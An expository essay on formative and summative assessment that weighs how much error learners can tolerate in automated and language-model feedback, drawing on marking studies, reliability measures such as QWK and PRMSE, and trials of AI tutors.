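# Formative and summative assessment: how much error learners can tolerate in automated feedback

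## Formative and summative assessment, and the mistakes automated feedback makes

Automated feedback is any mark, error flag, correction, hint or explanation that software gives on a learner's work. It can be used for summative or formative assessment. Summative assessment records or certifies what a learner has achieved, as a final exam does. In formative assessment, teachers or learners use the results to change teaching or learning while it is still going on, as when a student revises a draft after reading comments on it. Software makes mistakes in both roles, and people disagree about where the mistakes matter more. A common view is that grades must be accurate while feedback for learning may sometimes be wrong. Others think that learners need accuracy most, or that whether an assessment is formative or summative doesn't determine how much its mistakes matter.

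In January 2024, students at the University of Munich took a practice exam on a platform that sent each answer, with the lecturer's model solution, to GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text). One question asked what a regression coefficient of 0.3021 meant for the relation between household income and vacation spending. Ten students correctly wrote that for each additional euro of income, people spend on average 0.3021 euro more on vacations. The software marked this answer wrong and gave 30 cents as the right figure instead. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, suspect that the software made this mistake because the lecturer's model solution read "30 cents".

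The university had used the same questions in the real exam a year earlier. Suppose the software had marked that exam too, and had made the same mistake on the same answer. Would the mistake matter equally in both cases? In the exam, a student loses a point that she earned, and the grade remains after the course ends. In the practice session she loses no points, but if she was unsure what a coefficient is, she may abandon a correct understanding of it while preparing for the exam.

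### Where the distinction came from

Michael Scriven, one of the founders of evaluation as a discipline, introduced the terms "formative" and "summative" in 1967 to describe two roles of curriculum evaluation. Wiliam (2006) quotes the original passage in *Formative Assessment*. Formative evaluation contributes to "the on-going improvement of the curriculum". Summative evaluation helps administrators decide whether the finished curriculum is enough of an advance on the alternatives to justify the expense of adopting it. Scriven later borrowed an analogy from his colleague Robert Stake, which Clinton and Hattie (2024) repeat in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*: when the cook tastes the soup, that is formative, and when the guests taste it, that is summative.

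Two years after Scriven applied the distinction to programmes, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom applied it to students. Bloom's formative evaluation meant brief tests that give "feedback and correctives at each stage in the teaching-learning process". He accepted that teachers might also grade these tests, but expected them to work better if kept separate from grading. By Clinton and Hattie's account, Scriven objected when Bloom and colleagues began to describe tests themselves as formative or summative, because anyone can interpret any test either way.

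Later writers mostly came to agree with Scriven on this point. Wiliam (2014), in *Formative assessment and contingency in the regulation of learning processes*, argues that the difference depends on how the evidence is used, regardless of the kind of test. For example, a state test designed to certify achievement serves a formative function when a district science supervisor uses the spring scores to plan summer workshops for teachers.

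There is no agreed definition of formative assessment. Brookhart and DePascale (2025), in *Assessment to Inform Teaching and Learning*, describe a range. Under the loosest definitions, a process is formative if it provides information about what students think. Stricter ones require that the information be potentially useful, or that someone use it with the intention of improving performance. The strictest require that performance actually improve. Under the strictest definition, harmful feedback cannot be formative, and "formative feedback helps learning" is true by definition. Studying how wrong feedback affects learners therefore requires one of the looser definitions.

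Brookhart and DePascale adopt the definition of formative assessment that Paul Black and Dylan Wiliam proposed in 2009. Under this definition, evidence functions formatively to the extent that teachers or learners use it to make decisions that are "likely to be better, or better founded" than the ones they would have made without it. Wiliam points out that this does not require every inference to be correct. Feedback can therefore be wrong some of the time and still meet the definition, provided that learners who follow it tend to do better than they would have with no feedback.

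In *Formative assessment*, a critical review of the field, Bennett (2011) adds that one assessment can serve both purposes at once, one primary and the other secondary. He sets this out in a small table, described below.

| | Recording what students have learned | Supporting their learning |
|---|---|---|
| Summative assessment | primary purpose | secondary purpose |
| Formative assessment | secondary purpose | primary purpose |

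A well-made final exam supports learning because students study for it, recalling material strengthens their memory of it, and the results can show a teacher what to teach again. A term of practice exercises also gives a teacher a fair impression of what each student can do. Bennett thinks formative uses can bear more uncertainty than summative ones, but his table also implies that an assessment's label does not cover every way people will use its results. The Munich questions, for example, moved from one row to the other in a single year.

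### What automated feedback consists of

In *Focus on Formative Feedback*, a review of research, Shute (2008) arranges kinds of feedback roughly by complexity, from saying only whether an answer is correct to diagnosing the learner's particular misconception. The main kinds can be illustrated with a student who is asked to expand 3(x + 4) and writes 3x + 4.

| Kind of feedback | What the student sees |
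|---|---|
| Score | 0 out of 1 |
| Right-or-wrong verdict | Incorrect |
| Error flag | The 4 in her answer, highlighted |
| Correction | 3x + 12 |
| Hint | What does the 3 outside the bracket multiply? |
| Explanation | The 3 multiplies both terms inside the bracket, so the 4 becomes 12. |

Researchers often divide the components of feedback into two groups, simple and elaborated. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) summarises a list by the psychologist Susanne Narciss, in which the simple components are performance, result and correct response. The elaborated components concern the rules of the task, the concepts behind it, the learner's mistakes, how to proceed, and how learners monitor their own thinking. The list fits mathematics better than essays. Writing teachers often ask students to clarify what they meant and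 leave the rewording to them, so there may be no correct response to check the feedback against.

An explanation has more room for error than a verdict because it contains several claims, any of which can be wrong, while a verdict contains only one. Explanations are still more worth having on the whole, because elaborated feedback generally has stronger effects on learning, as Brookhart and DePascale report. They caution, however, that most of the studies measured performance at the time and not long-term learning.

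It also matters when the software produces the text. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports a tutoring experiment in which participants wrote equations for described situations. One group saw only a verdict, their own answer and the correct equation. Another also saw an explanation and a labelled diagram, which language models had generated in advance and which were the same for every participant. A third group was offered a personalised explanation. A teacher can check a prepared explanation once, before any learner reads it. If a model writes a new explanation for each answer, each one needs its own check or goes unchecked.

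### Four kinds of mistake

A false acceptance occurs when the software marks wrong work as right. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the marking system gave points to some solutions that were completely wrong. Students seldom complain about points they did not earn, so these mistakes tend to go undiscovered.

A false rejection is correct work that the software marks as wrong, like the 0.3021 euro answer. Sometimes the rejection is only partial. One chemistry student matched the right two pKa values (measures of how readily an acid gives up its hydrogen) to the right hydrogen atoms, but the system gave her only some of the points for supposedly mixing up the atoms. False rejections are not unique to software. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students described ten tutor mistakes, and in four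 of them the tutor judged a correct answer incorrect. The ten mistakes split evenly between the human-tutor and AI-tutor conditions, but the numbers are too small to establish much.

A wrong explanation is feedback whose reason, correction or advice is mistaken, whether or not its verdict is right. For example, one question in the Munich exam involved a variable that took the value 1 for households with children and 0 for households without. In thirty comments, GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. A student who believed such a comment would read the coefficient as the effect of each further child, when it gives the difference between households with children and households without. This could happen even to a student whose answer was right and was marked right.

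Some explanations are wrong even though every sentence in them is true. Fourteen comments showed one valid formula for the chi-squared statistic, a measure of how far two variables are associated, but then described the steps of a different valid formula.

An omission is feedback that leaves out something the learner needed. Six of the Munich comments discussed two correlation coefficients, Pearson's and Spearman's, without mentioning that Spearman's suits ordinal data (ranked data, such as school grades). Omissions are harder to count than other kinds of mistake because someone has to decide what the learner needed. Herklotz and colleagues found that many of the faulty explanations were more insufficient for the course than plainly false, and that the instructor would have put things differently or added something.

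A study's headline result can depend heavily on how it treats omissions. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an evaluation in which two experienced instructors checked 30 language-model explanations of logical errors in beginners' programs. Twenty-eight of the explanations (93%) identified at least one real error, but only ten (33%) were free of both inaccuracies and omissions.

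### Counting mistakes

The term "false positive" usually has opposite meanings in studies of answer marking and studies of grammar checking. In answer marking, it usually means wrong work that the software passes. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, by Li, Hsu and colleagues, uses it this way, as do the chemistry study and *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026). In grammar checking, the "positive" is an error that the software has detected, so a "false positive" is correct writing that it flags. A reader who assumes the term means the same thing in both literatures will mistake one kind of error for the other. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion.

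Two measures describe how well a system finds errors. Precision is the share of the system's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that it flags. If an essay contains 20 errors and a checker flags 7 places, 5 of which are real errors, its precision is 5/7 (about 71%) and its recall is 5/20 (25%).

- Precision is 5/7, or about 71%.
- Recall is 5/20, or 25%.

The 2 bad flags are false rejections. The 15 errors the checker missed are in effect false acceptances, at least for a writer who assumes an unmarked sentence is correct. Roughly, precision affects how far she can trust a flag, and recall affects how far she can trust the absence of one.

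Plain accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is a poor measure of a checker. If the essay has 400 words and each error is a single word, the checker above is wrong about 17 words (2 bad flags and 15 misses), so it is about 96% accurate. A checker that never flags anything would be wrong about 20 words and still be 95% accurate.

Raising a checker's precision usually lowers its recall. Suppose a text contains 20 errors. If the checker flags only what it scores as nearly certain, it might flag 3 places, all of them real errors, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 15%. If it flags anything doubtful, it might flag 30 places, 15 of them real errors, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 75%. Which setting is better depends on how much false flags and missed errors each harm the person reading the flags. *Evaluating performance of grammatical error detection to maximize learning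 effect* (Nagata and Nakatani, 2010) compares how much learners gained from precision-oriented and recall-oriented detection.

Both measures also depend on a human's list of the real errors, which can vary from one person to another. For example, one teacher might correct "He suggested me to take the bus" by changing "suggested" to "advised", while another might keep the verb and write "suggested that I take the bus". A checker that flags only the word "suggested" has found the error according to the first correction but missed it according to the second. "Precision" also has a different meaning in marking studies that count correct answers as the positives, where it is the share of accepted answers that deserved acceptance.

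Reliability is how consistent a result would be if the marker graded the work again or the learner retook the test. A marker can be highly reliable and still be wrong, because reliability measures only consistency.

Software that gives consistent verdicts may give much less consistent comments. On one multiple-choice question in the Munich exam, Herklotz and colleagues compared the comments given to students who had all chosen exactly the right options. Each confirmed the choices, but one gave only a one-line reason, another added why the remaining option was wrong, and a third went on to explain the concepts. A system can also be perfectly reliable but wrong, as it would be if it rejected 0.3021 euro from every student who wrote it.

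## The case for strict accuracy in grades and tolerance in feedback for learning

The common view is that grades need to be more accurate than feedback for learning because a wrong grade does more harm. It can make someone fail or lose a university place, and it is hard to undo. A wrong comment on a practice exercise is one of many, and the learner can ignore it or find out later that it was wrong. If this view is right, the same software could be accurate enough for homework but not for a final exam.

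### What a wrong grade does

Universities and employers use grades to compare people, so a mistake in one student's grade can harm another student. If a course admits the 100 applicants with the highest grades, a false acceptance that lifts one applicant into the top 100 pushes another out, even if that person's own exam was marked correctly. When practice software passes a wrong answer, it doesn't harm other students in this way.

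Grades also magnify small differences, because a mark or two that changes nothing for most students decides whether a student at the boundary passes or fails.

Few marks are reviewed after students receive them. According to Tes, a magazine for teachers, reviewers rechecked 404,845 (2.7%) of the almost 15 million component marks in the summer 2025 GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at about 16. In England, a review can change a grade only if the reviewer finds a marking error and correcting it moves the total into a different grade.

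### A score near the pass mark

Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 60 and a student's true score is 62. Her true score is the average she would get if a great many competent markers marked her script. Suppose also that the error in a single marking follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 4 marks, so about two-thirds of markings land within 4 marks of her true score. She fails if the error lowers her mark by more than 2, which is half a standard deviation. This happens about 31% of the time.

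If two people mark the script independently and the exam board averages their scores, the standard deviation of the error falls to 4/√2, or about 2.83 marks. A loss of 2 marks is then 0.71 standard deviations, and the chance of a wrongful fail drops to about 24%. The same calculation gives the chances for other students who deserve to pass.

| True score | One marking | Average of two | Average of four |
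|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| 62 | 31% | 24% | 16% |
| 64 | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| 68 | 2% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

Extra markings do little for a student one mark above the pass mark. The student on 62 would need eleven independent markings to bring the chance of a wrongful fail below 5%. A student whose true score is 58 has a 31% chance of wrongly passing after one marking.

Some testing programmes pay to have answers marked twice. In Massachusetts, two separate scorers mark every high school mathematics and science answer that students write out, according to the state Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*.

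Averaging helps only to the extent that the errors are independent. Suppose half of the error variance comes from a source that all the markings share, such as a model solution that wrongly requires an answer in cents. Two markings then leave the student on 62 with a 28% chance of failing, and no number of further markings brings it below 24%. Running one program repeatedly is likely to produce shared errors of this kind. Carnegie Mellon University's *Generative AI for Grading & Feedback*, a guide for instructors, describes a 2023 analysis in which GPT-4 graded each handwritten physics solution 15 times and still awarded more points than the human graders did.

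### How consistent human markers are

Software is usually judged against human markers, who also disagree with one another. Testing organisations work hard to limit this disagreement. ETS, a large American testing organisation, asks in its 2021 *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* that raters pass a qualifying test before they score real answers. Supervisors then mix in answers that experts have already scored and check how closely each rater matches the experts. ETS adds that a low-stakes test may not need such close monitoring. The common view is that the accuracy required of software should also depend on the stakes.

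Exam boards in England also plant pre-marked answers among the ones an examiner marks. In 2014, Ofqual, the exams regulator, recommended developing measures of marking consistency, and it later used these answers to build them. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) sets out the method, and a 2018 update with the same title extends it to whole qualifications. The main measure is the probability that a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, which is the grade they would get from senior examiners' marks.

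For a single exam paper, the probability of receiving the correct grade was just over 62% in history and above 85% in physics, Spanish and French, according to Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*. Ofqual told the newspaper that these figures did not show that overall grades were inaccurate, because they described individual papers. Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* reports that whole qualifications are generally graded more consistently than the papers they consist of, as one would expect if errors on different papers partly cancel.

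Even so, the differences between subjects are large. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, published by a British higher education think tank, uses Ofqual's figures to estimate how many students taking three A levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, receive three correct grades. About 81 of every 100 candidates in mathematics, further mathematics and physics do, compared with about 20 of every 100 in English language, English literature and history. If mistakes in different subjects are independent, an average of about 93% of grades are correct in the first group and 58% in the second.

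"Correct" here means "the same as the senior examiners' grade", and people dispute whether a different grade in an essay subject is an error. Two experienced examiners can give the same history essay different marks for good reasons. Ofqual called the differences between subjects "inevitable". It also stresses that grades are rarely far off. Tes reports that the probability of receiving a grade within one grade of the definitive one was above 0.95 in every qualification Ofqual examined. In a 2025 reply to a parliamentary question, Ofqual maintained that marking is generally good and comparable with marking in other countries. An opinion piece in FE News complains that the 2018 report, which covers 14 subjects, is still the only public source on how reliable whole grades are.

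Human marking doesn't always meet a standard of strict accuracy in grades, so the common view has to be that software should mark at least as well as the people it replaces. There is still a reason to be stricter with software. One examiner's odd habit affects the scripts that examiner marks, while a program's odd habit affects every candidate who gives the same kind of answer. If the program's habit took exactly one mark from every candidate, the board could lower the pass mark by one, but that wouldn't correct a habit that penalises only students who wrote "0.3021 euro".

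### Judging software against human markers

Researchers usually judge marking software by how closely its scores agree with human scores. Plain percentage agreement is too crude for this. It counts a 5 where the human gave a 6 as just as bad as a 1, and two markers who both give mostly 3s will often agree by luck. The standard measure, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), deals with both problems. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) uses the 5-for-6 and 1-for-6 cases to explain it. QWK squares the size of each disagreement, adds up the squares, and compares the total with what chance would produce:

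QWK = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance)

A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose one marker gives three essays 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 2, 1 and 3. The squared disagreements are 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 2. Pairing the two sets of scores at random would give an average total of 4, so QWK is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

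In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed guidelines that testing organisations still commonly use.

- The QWK or correlation between software and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- The QWK between software and a human should be less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans.
- The average software score and the average human score should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

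The reasoning behind 0.70 is that a correlation of that size squares to about 0.5, so the software accounts for roughly half the variation in scores. The framework covers software that works alongside human markers on high-stakes tests. Under the framework, evaluators also need evidence beyond agreement, including how the scores relate to independent measures and how they affect subgroups of candidates.

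A fixed QWK threshold can mislead. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena take the three essays above and change both markers' score for the third essay from 3 to 4. The markers still disagree by one mark on the same two essays, but the total expected by chance rises to 9.33 and QWK rises to about 0.79, so a program that would have failed the 0.70 test now passes it.

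The same thing happened with real essays. The three researchers trained a program on one set of essays, each scored by two people, from the public benchmark ASAP. QWK was 0.66 when the target was the average of the two human scores and 0.74 when it was the sum of the same two scores.

Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, find that QWK can also be unstable or misleading depending on the dataset's size, its balance of scores and the range of the scale. They recommend variants of Gwet's AC2, another measure of agreement. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adds that QWK's squared penalty may not match what a one-point difference means in the marking scheme.

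Human scores also contain errors, so even a perfect program would not agree with them completely. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculates the highest QWK a program could reach by treating each human score as a true score plus random error. Suppose true differences between essays account for half of the variation in one marker's scores, a reliability of 0.5. Averaging two markers' scores raises the reliability to 0.67. A perfect program compared with those averages would reach a QWK of about √0.67, or 0.82. A program as error-prone as one human marker would reach √(0.5 × 0.67), or 0.58.

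These invented figures are close to the real ones for ELLIPSE, a benchmark of essays by learners of English. The table gives Uto's averages for both benchmarks, with the strongest of the programs compared on each.

| Benchmark | Two humans with each other | Program as good as one human | Perfect program | Strongest program compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

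On ELLIPSE, a program as good as a trained human would fail the 0.70 test, and so would the strongest program, although it does considerably better than one human. The comparison is rough because the strongest programs' results came from slightly different set-ups. Uto also warns that the ceilings are too high if the human markers share a bias, since averaging doesn't remove it.

ETS researchers have proposed replacing QWK with a measure that allows for human error, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). Someone who knew nothing about an answer could do no better than guess the average score. PRMSE is the share of the squared error in that guess that the software removes, measured against the true score:

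PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between software score and true score ÷ variance of true scores)

The two measures can differ sharply. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, mention a question on which the software had a QWK of 0.86 but a PRMSE of 0.25.

The researchers also tested how much a low PRMSE matters to candidates. They chose a question that asked pupils to describe a picture, from an English proficiency test taken by 11,532 school pupils. The automated scores for this question were very accurate. The researchers deliberately made them worse, recalculated everyone's results, and counted how many pupils kept the performance level that human scoring would have given them. They did this for the full test, where the question carried about 5% of the points, and for a shortened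 version, where it carried about 9%.

| PRMSE of the question's scores | Same level, full test | Same level, short test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (original scores) | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.70 | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| 0.46 | 96.8% | 90.0% |

One badly marked question out of sixteen moved a tenth of the pupils to a different level. Casabianca and colleagues suggest avoiding software with a PRMSE below 0.70 unless other evidence supports it. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they would also consider how much the question counts and what the result is used to decide. They studied only one question, so the cut-offs are tentative. If software marked several questions on a test, each might need a higher PRMSE.

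Some newer evaluations report several measures. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) gives QWK, the average error size, the consistency across repeated runs, and the bias, meaning whether the software is too harsh or too generous on average. Bias matters a lot near a pass mark. If the software is one mark too harsh, the student with a true score of 62 has a 40% chance of failing instead of 31%.

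Measures like these can also help decide which answers a person should mark. On its state tests, Texas sends answers to human scorers when the scoring engine's confidence is low. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* evaluates this engine.

### Why learning can bear more mistakes

Bennett gives the best-known defence of the other half of the common view, that feedback for learning can tolerate some error. He points out that teachers cannot directly observe what a student understands, so any judgement about it is an inference. For example, a student who expands 3(x + 4) as 3x + 4 may have made a careless slip, may believe that the 3 multiplies only the first term, or may never have learned the rule. A reminder is enough to correct a slip, but a misconception may need a lot of teaching. Bennett regards the teacher's first guess as a hypothesis, which the teacher can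 test by setting another problem or asking the student to explain her answer.

Bennett says a teacher can tolerate more uncertainty "when the consequences of misjudgement are low" and she can reverse her decisions. In his view, formative assessment certainly meets both conditions. But he still thinks accuracy matters there, because the more certain the teacher is, the better she can adjust her teaching. She wastes a lesson, for example, if she spends it on a misconception when the student only made a slip.

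Bennett extends the tolerance to bias, but here the argument is weaker, because random misjudgements tend to even out over a term, whereas bias recurs. He gives the example of a student still learning English whose mistakes in mathematics come from misreading the question. A teacher who speaks only English may easily miss the cause week after week. To counter bias, Bennett recommends gathering evidence from several sources and occasions, and asking others about groups of students the teacher knows less well.

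Bennett's argument also concerns a teacher who will see the student again. Feedback from software often goes straight to the learner, with no teacher forming or testing a hypothesis. A wrong comment can still be reversed in principle, but only if someone finds the error. Bennett's conditions therefore depend on whether learners notice mistakes in the feedback or the software's later feedback corrects them.

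Defenders of tolerance also argue that software can give learners more feedback than a teacher can. Suppose a correct comment does one unit of good and a wrong comment does one unit of harm. A teacher who has time to comment on one draft, and is right in 95% of her comments, does 0.9 units of net good per comment. Software that is right 80% of the time does 0.6 units per comment, but if it comments on ten drafts, it does more than six times as much good in total.

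The conclusion depends heavily on how much harm a wrong comment does. If it does three units of harm, the software does a net 0.2 units of good per comment, which over ten drafts is still more than the teacher does (2 units against 0.8). If it does four units of harm, the software does no net good. In general, if a wrong comment does h times as much harm as a correct one does good, feedback is worth giving as long as fewer than 1 in (1 + h) comments are wrong. This calculation assumes that every round of comments helps equally, but a tenth round probably helps less than the first.

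Automated feedback is also faster. A comment that arrives while a student is still working on a problem can change her next attempt, while a better comment two weeks later may not. A teacher with 120 students can't respond to every practice answer, so the realistic alternative to automated feedback is often no comment at all. Comparing the software with an attentive private tutor therefore holds it to a standard that few schools could meet either.

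A learner can also ignore feedback she thinks is wrong, which a candidate can't do with a grade. If a grammar checker flags a sentence she knows is correct, she leaves it alone and loses a few seconds. This freedom protects her only when she can tell that the flag is wrong, and beginners are often the least able to do so.

Carnegie Mellon's guide comes close to the common view. It says AI feedback may be a helpful supplement during practice and on drafts, but is a poor replacement for an instructor's feedback on writing and other complicated work. But the guide is stricter about mistakes in feedback, and says instructors should review and amend the software's output before students rely on it.

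### Trials of automated help

If imperfect feedback is better than none, students who receive it should learn more than students who don't. Researchers have tested this in several trials, with mixed results.

*LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) studied 885 college students training to be tutors. The trainees took short online lessons on skills such as praising students well, and wrote what they would say to a student in a given situation. For each lesson, the researchers assigned trainees to a group that either could or could not request an explanation from GPT-3.5, an older language model. Both groups received corrective feedback that involved no language model.

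Trainees who used the AI feedback scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on the post-test than everyone else. This difference is small, and the users may have been more motivated to begin with, since they had chosen to ask for help. After the researchers adjusted for that, the feedback showed significant benefits of 0.28 and 0.33 standard deviations in two of the seven lessons. In a lesson on reacting to students' errors, trainees without access averaged 73%, while those who used the feedback averaged 64%. That gap is weak evidence, because for some lessons there was a period when everyone had access, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

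Thomas and colleagues also summarise earlier studies. In one randomised trial, high school students learning English improved their essay revisions more after AI feedback than students who received none. In a mathematics study, hints from ChatGPT and hints written by human tutors produced comparable gains. In a trial with trainee teachers, ChatGPT's feedback improved their writing more than feedback from human experts did.

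Trials of AI tutors in schools have been less encouraging. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho review two of them. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the same as for Khan Academy practice without the AI and far below the 0.32 that a meta-analysis found for human tutoring. One likely reason is that students rarely used the tutor, turning to it just 17% of the time when they got something wrong during a session. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a GPT-4 tutor in high school mathematics. An unrestricted chatbot reduced students' learning. A version that gave hints avoided the loss, but students learned no more with it than with a textbook and notes.

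Asher and colleagues compared kinds of feedback in an experiment with 400 adults who couldn't yet write equations for situations such as fencing a field. One group had a conversation with an AI tutor that asked leading questions after each answer. On test questions similar to the practice ones, this group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than participants who read explanations, though their practice took nearly twice as long. Participants who read explanations, whether general or written for their own mistake, did not reliably outperform those who saw only the correct equation.

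That last result is a problem for the case for tolerance. The usual argument for accepting the extra mistakes that explanations bring is that explanations teach more, but in this experiment explanations did not detectably do so. In other research, though, elaborated feedback usually works better than bare corrections, and Asher and colleagues suggest that complete beginners may be unable to make much use of it.

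None of these trials varied the accuracy of the feedback, so none can show how much error learners can tolerate. Suppose students gain 0.10 standard deviations from software that is wrong in a tenth of its comments. Perfect feedback might have given a gain of 0.11 if the wrong comments did nothing, or 0.20 if they did a great deal of damage. The trial's result would be the same either way. The experiment by Asher and colleagues is especially uninformative on this point because their prompt gave the AI tutor the correct equation and a prepared explanation, which probably prevented many mistakes.

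A Google DeepMind trial of AI tutors, published in June 2026, found gains in mathematics in Sierra Leone, while a trial by Liu and colleagues, published that October, found lower final grades at an American university. Here too, we cannot tell how much the tutors' mistakes contributed to the results. To separate the effect of the mistakes from the effect of the help, researchers need to run experiments in which they deliberately make some of the feedback wrong.

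## The case for strict accuracy in feedback for learning

Some educators argue, contrary to the common view, that a mistake in feedback does more harm than a mistake in a grade, because feedback changes what a student knows rather than just reporting it.

Crispin Weston, a former history and philosophy teacher who has worked on technical standards for education software, argues for accuracy in formative assessment in *Why curriculum matters* (2017), a talk on his blog Ed Tech Now. He criticises a 2015 report by England's Commission on Assessment Without Levels, whose foreword places high-quality formative assessment at "the very heart of good teaching". Weston complains that the commission described standardised tests as accurate but asked only that teachers act on the results of formative assessment. He argues that if the results are wrong, the action will be wrong too. He calls wrong exam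 results "paper errors" but says wrong formative results do "real damage to people's real education".

The phrase "paper errors" understates how much grades matter, since a wrong grade can lose someone a university place. Weston also discusses formative assessment that is systematically wrong, so his argument doesn't show that occasional errors do much damage.

In *Why We Don't Talk About Summative and Formative Assessment*, Becky Allen and Matthew Evans, who write the blog 100% Assessment, credit Weston and reject the idea that formative assessment can be "rough and ready". They argue that every assessment leads to decisions, and that a decision is only as good as the inference behind it. But they ask for "a reasonable degree of accuracy", a milder demand than Weston's.

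### Novices cannot check what they read

Feedback to a beginner is a form of teaching. Richard Copeland, who works in quality assurance at a London business school, argues in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (2026) that feedback is one of the main ways students get access to an instructor's expertise. A student who reads that the 3 in 3(x + 4) multiplies only the x has been taught incorrect algebra.

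Beginners are less likely than experts to notice errors in feedback. The Learning Scientists' *Expert Thinking and AI (Part 2)* explains that experts work fluently in their own field, so they can detect an error when something feels slightly off. Most of the subject feels difficult to a beginner, so a wrong explanation may feel no stranger than a right one. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ceci n'est pas une explication* that the people most exposed to faulty feedback from language-learning software are the least likely to have the expertise to recognise it, so mistakes can compound over time.

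Some learners trust feedback even when they could test it. *A Multicriteria Evaluation for Data-Driven Programming Feedback Systems* (2022) describes a student who kept incorrect code because the system approved it, and ended up with a program that did not work even though four objectives were all marked green. That student could see the error by running the program, but a learner given a wrong explanation in statistics seldom has such a clear way to detect it.

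Learners do not always trust feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) cites a study in which students received comments on their academic writing without knowing who had written them. They rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments and fewer than 20% of their instructors'. This suggests that students can tell better feedback from worse on average, but it doesn't show that they rejected the comments that were wrong. Writers can also check a comment against what they meant to say, while a beginner in algebra has much less to check it against.

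Another reply is that a tutor's mistake can teach critical thinking if the student catches it. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) considers this, but the developers still chose to minimise false feedback because they think most mathematical falsehoods do students no good. Also, only students who catch the mistake benefit, and they needed the feedback least.

### Wrong explanations do not cancel out

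Marking errors partly cancel over a long test. Suppose an exam has 20 questions worth 5 marks each, and the error on each question has a standard deviation of half a mark, or 10% of the question's marks. If the errors are independent, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2 marks out of 100.

Marking errors can cancel out in a total score and still leave a student with wrong feedback on individual answers. If the software gives her one mark too many on question 4 and one too few on question 9, her total is right, but the software has marked a misconception as correct and a correct idea as wrong.

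AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had the AI agent Claude Code mark 60 handwritten midterm papers from a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. On the 20 papers used to test agreement, its totals differed from the instructor's by an average of only 0.85 marks out of 20. Of its comments on lost marks, 92.8% were accurate. At that rate, a student who loses marks on five questions has about a 31% chance of reading at least one inaccurate comment, if the mistakes are independent. AlGhamdi considers a substantively wrong comment "worse than useless" because it misleads.

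AlGhamdi's results also show that marking errors don't always cancel out. The software's totals were on average 0.68 marks higher than the instructor's, and the average size of the difference, in either direction, was 0.85 marks. About nine-tenths of the discrepancy must therefore have been over-marking. Across the 20 papers, the software gave roughly 15 marks too many and fewer than 2 too few. A longer test would not remove this bias.

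Students can sometimes correct a wrong explanation by comparing it with others. A student who reads five comments on the same idea, four of them right, may notice that the fifth conflicts with the rest. This works only if the mistakes vary. In the Munich practice exam, Herklotz and colleagues found the same misreading of one variable in thirty comments, so a further comment on that variable might well have repeated it.

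### Nobody appeals against a practice comment

A student who loses marks has a reason to complain. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (2026), published by the education news site EdSurge, the engineering teacher Steven Swanson describes software he built after he returned from two days of field trips to find about 450 ungraded assignments. It drafted grades and comments, and could send them to students before he had read them. A few times it took off points for work it had missed, usually because a screenshot had cut off the edge of the page or the writing was too faint. The students came to him, and he checked their work and gave the points back.

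Swanson was surprised to find that students will readily tell him the AI got something wrong but won't tell him to his face that he did. So students may find automated marking easier to dispute than a teacher's.

But the disputes Swanson describes were all about lost points. A student who gets full marks and a misleading comment has no lost points to dispute. One student thanked Swanson for an encouraging comment that had led him to redo and resubmit an assignment. Swanson had never seen the comment. It was accurate, but if it had been wrong, probably neither of them would have found out. Swanson stopped returning feedback automatically in April 2026 and now reviews all draft feedback before a student sees it.

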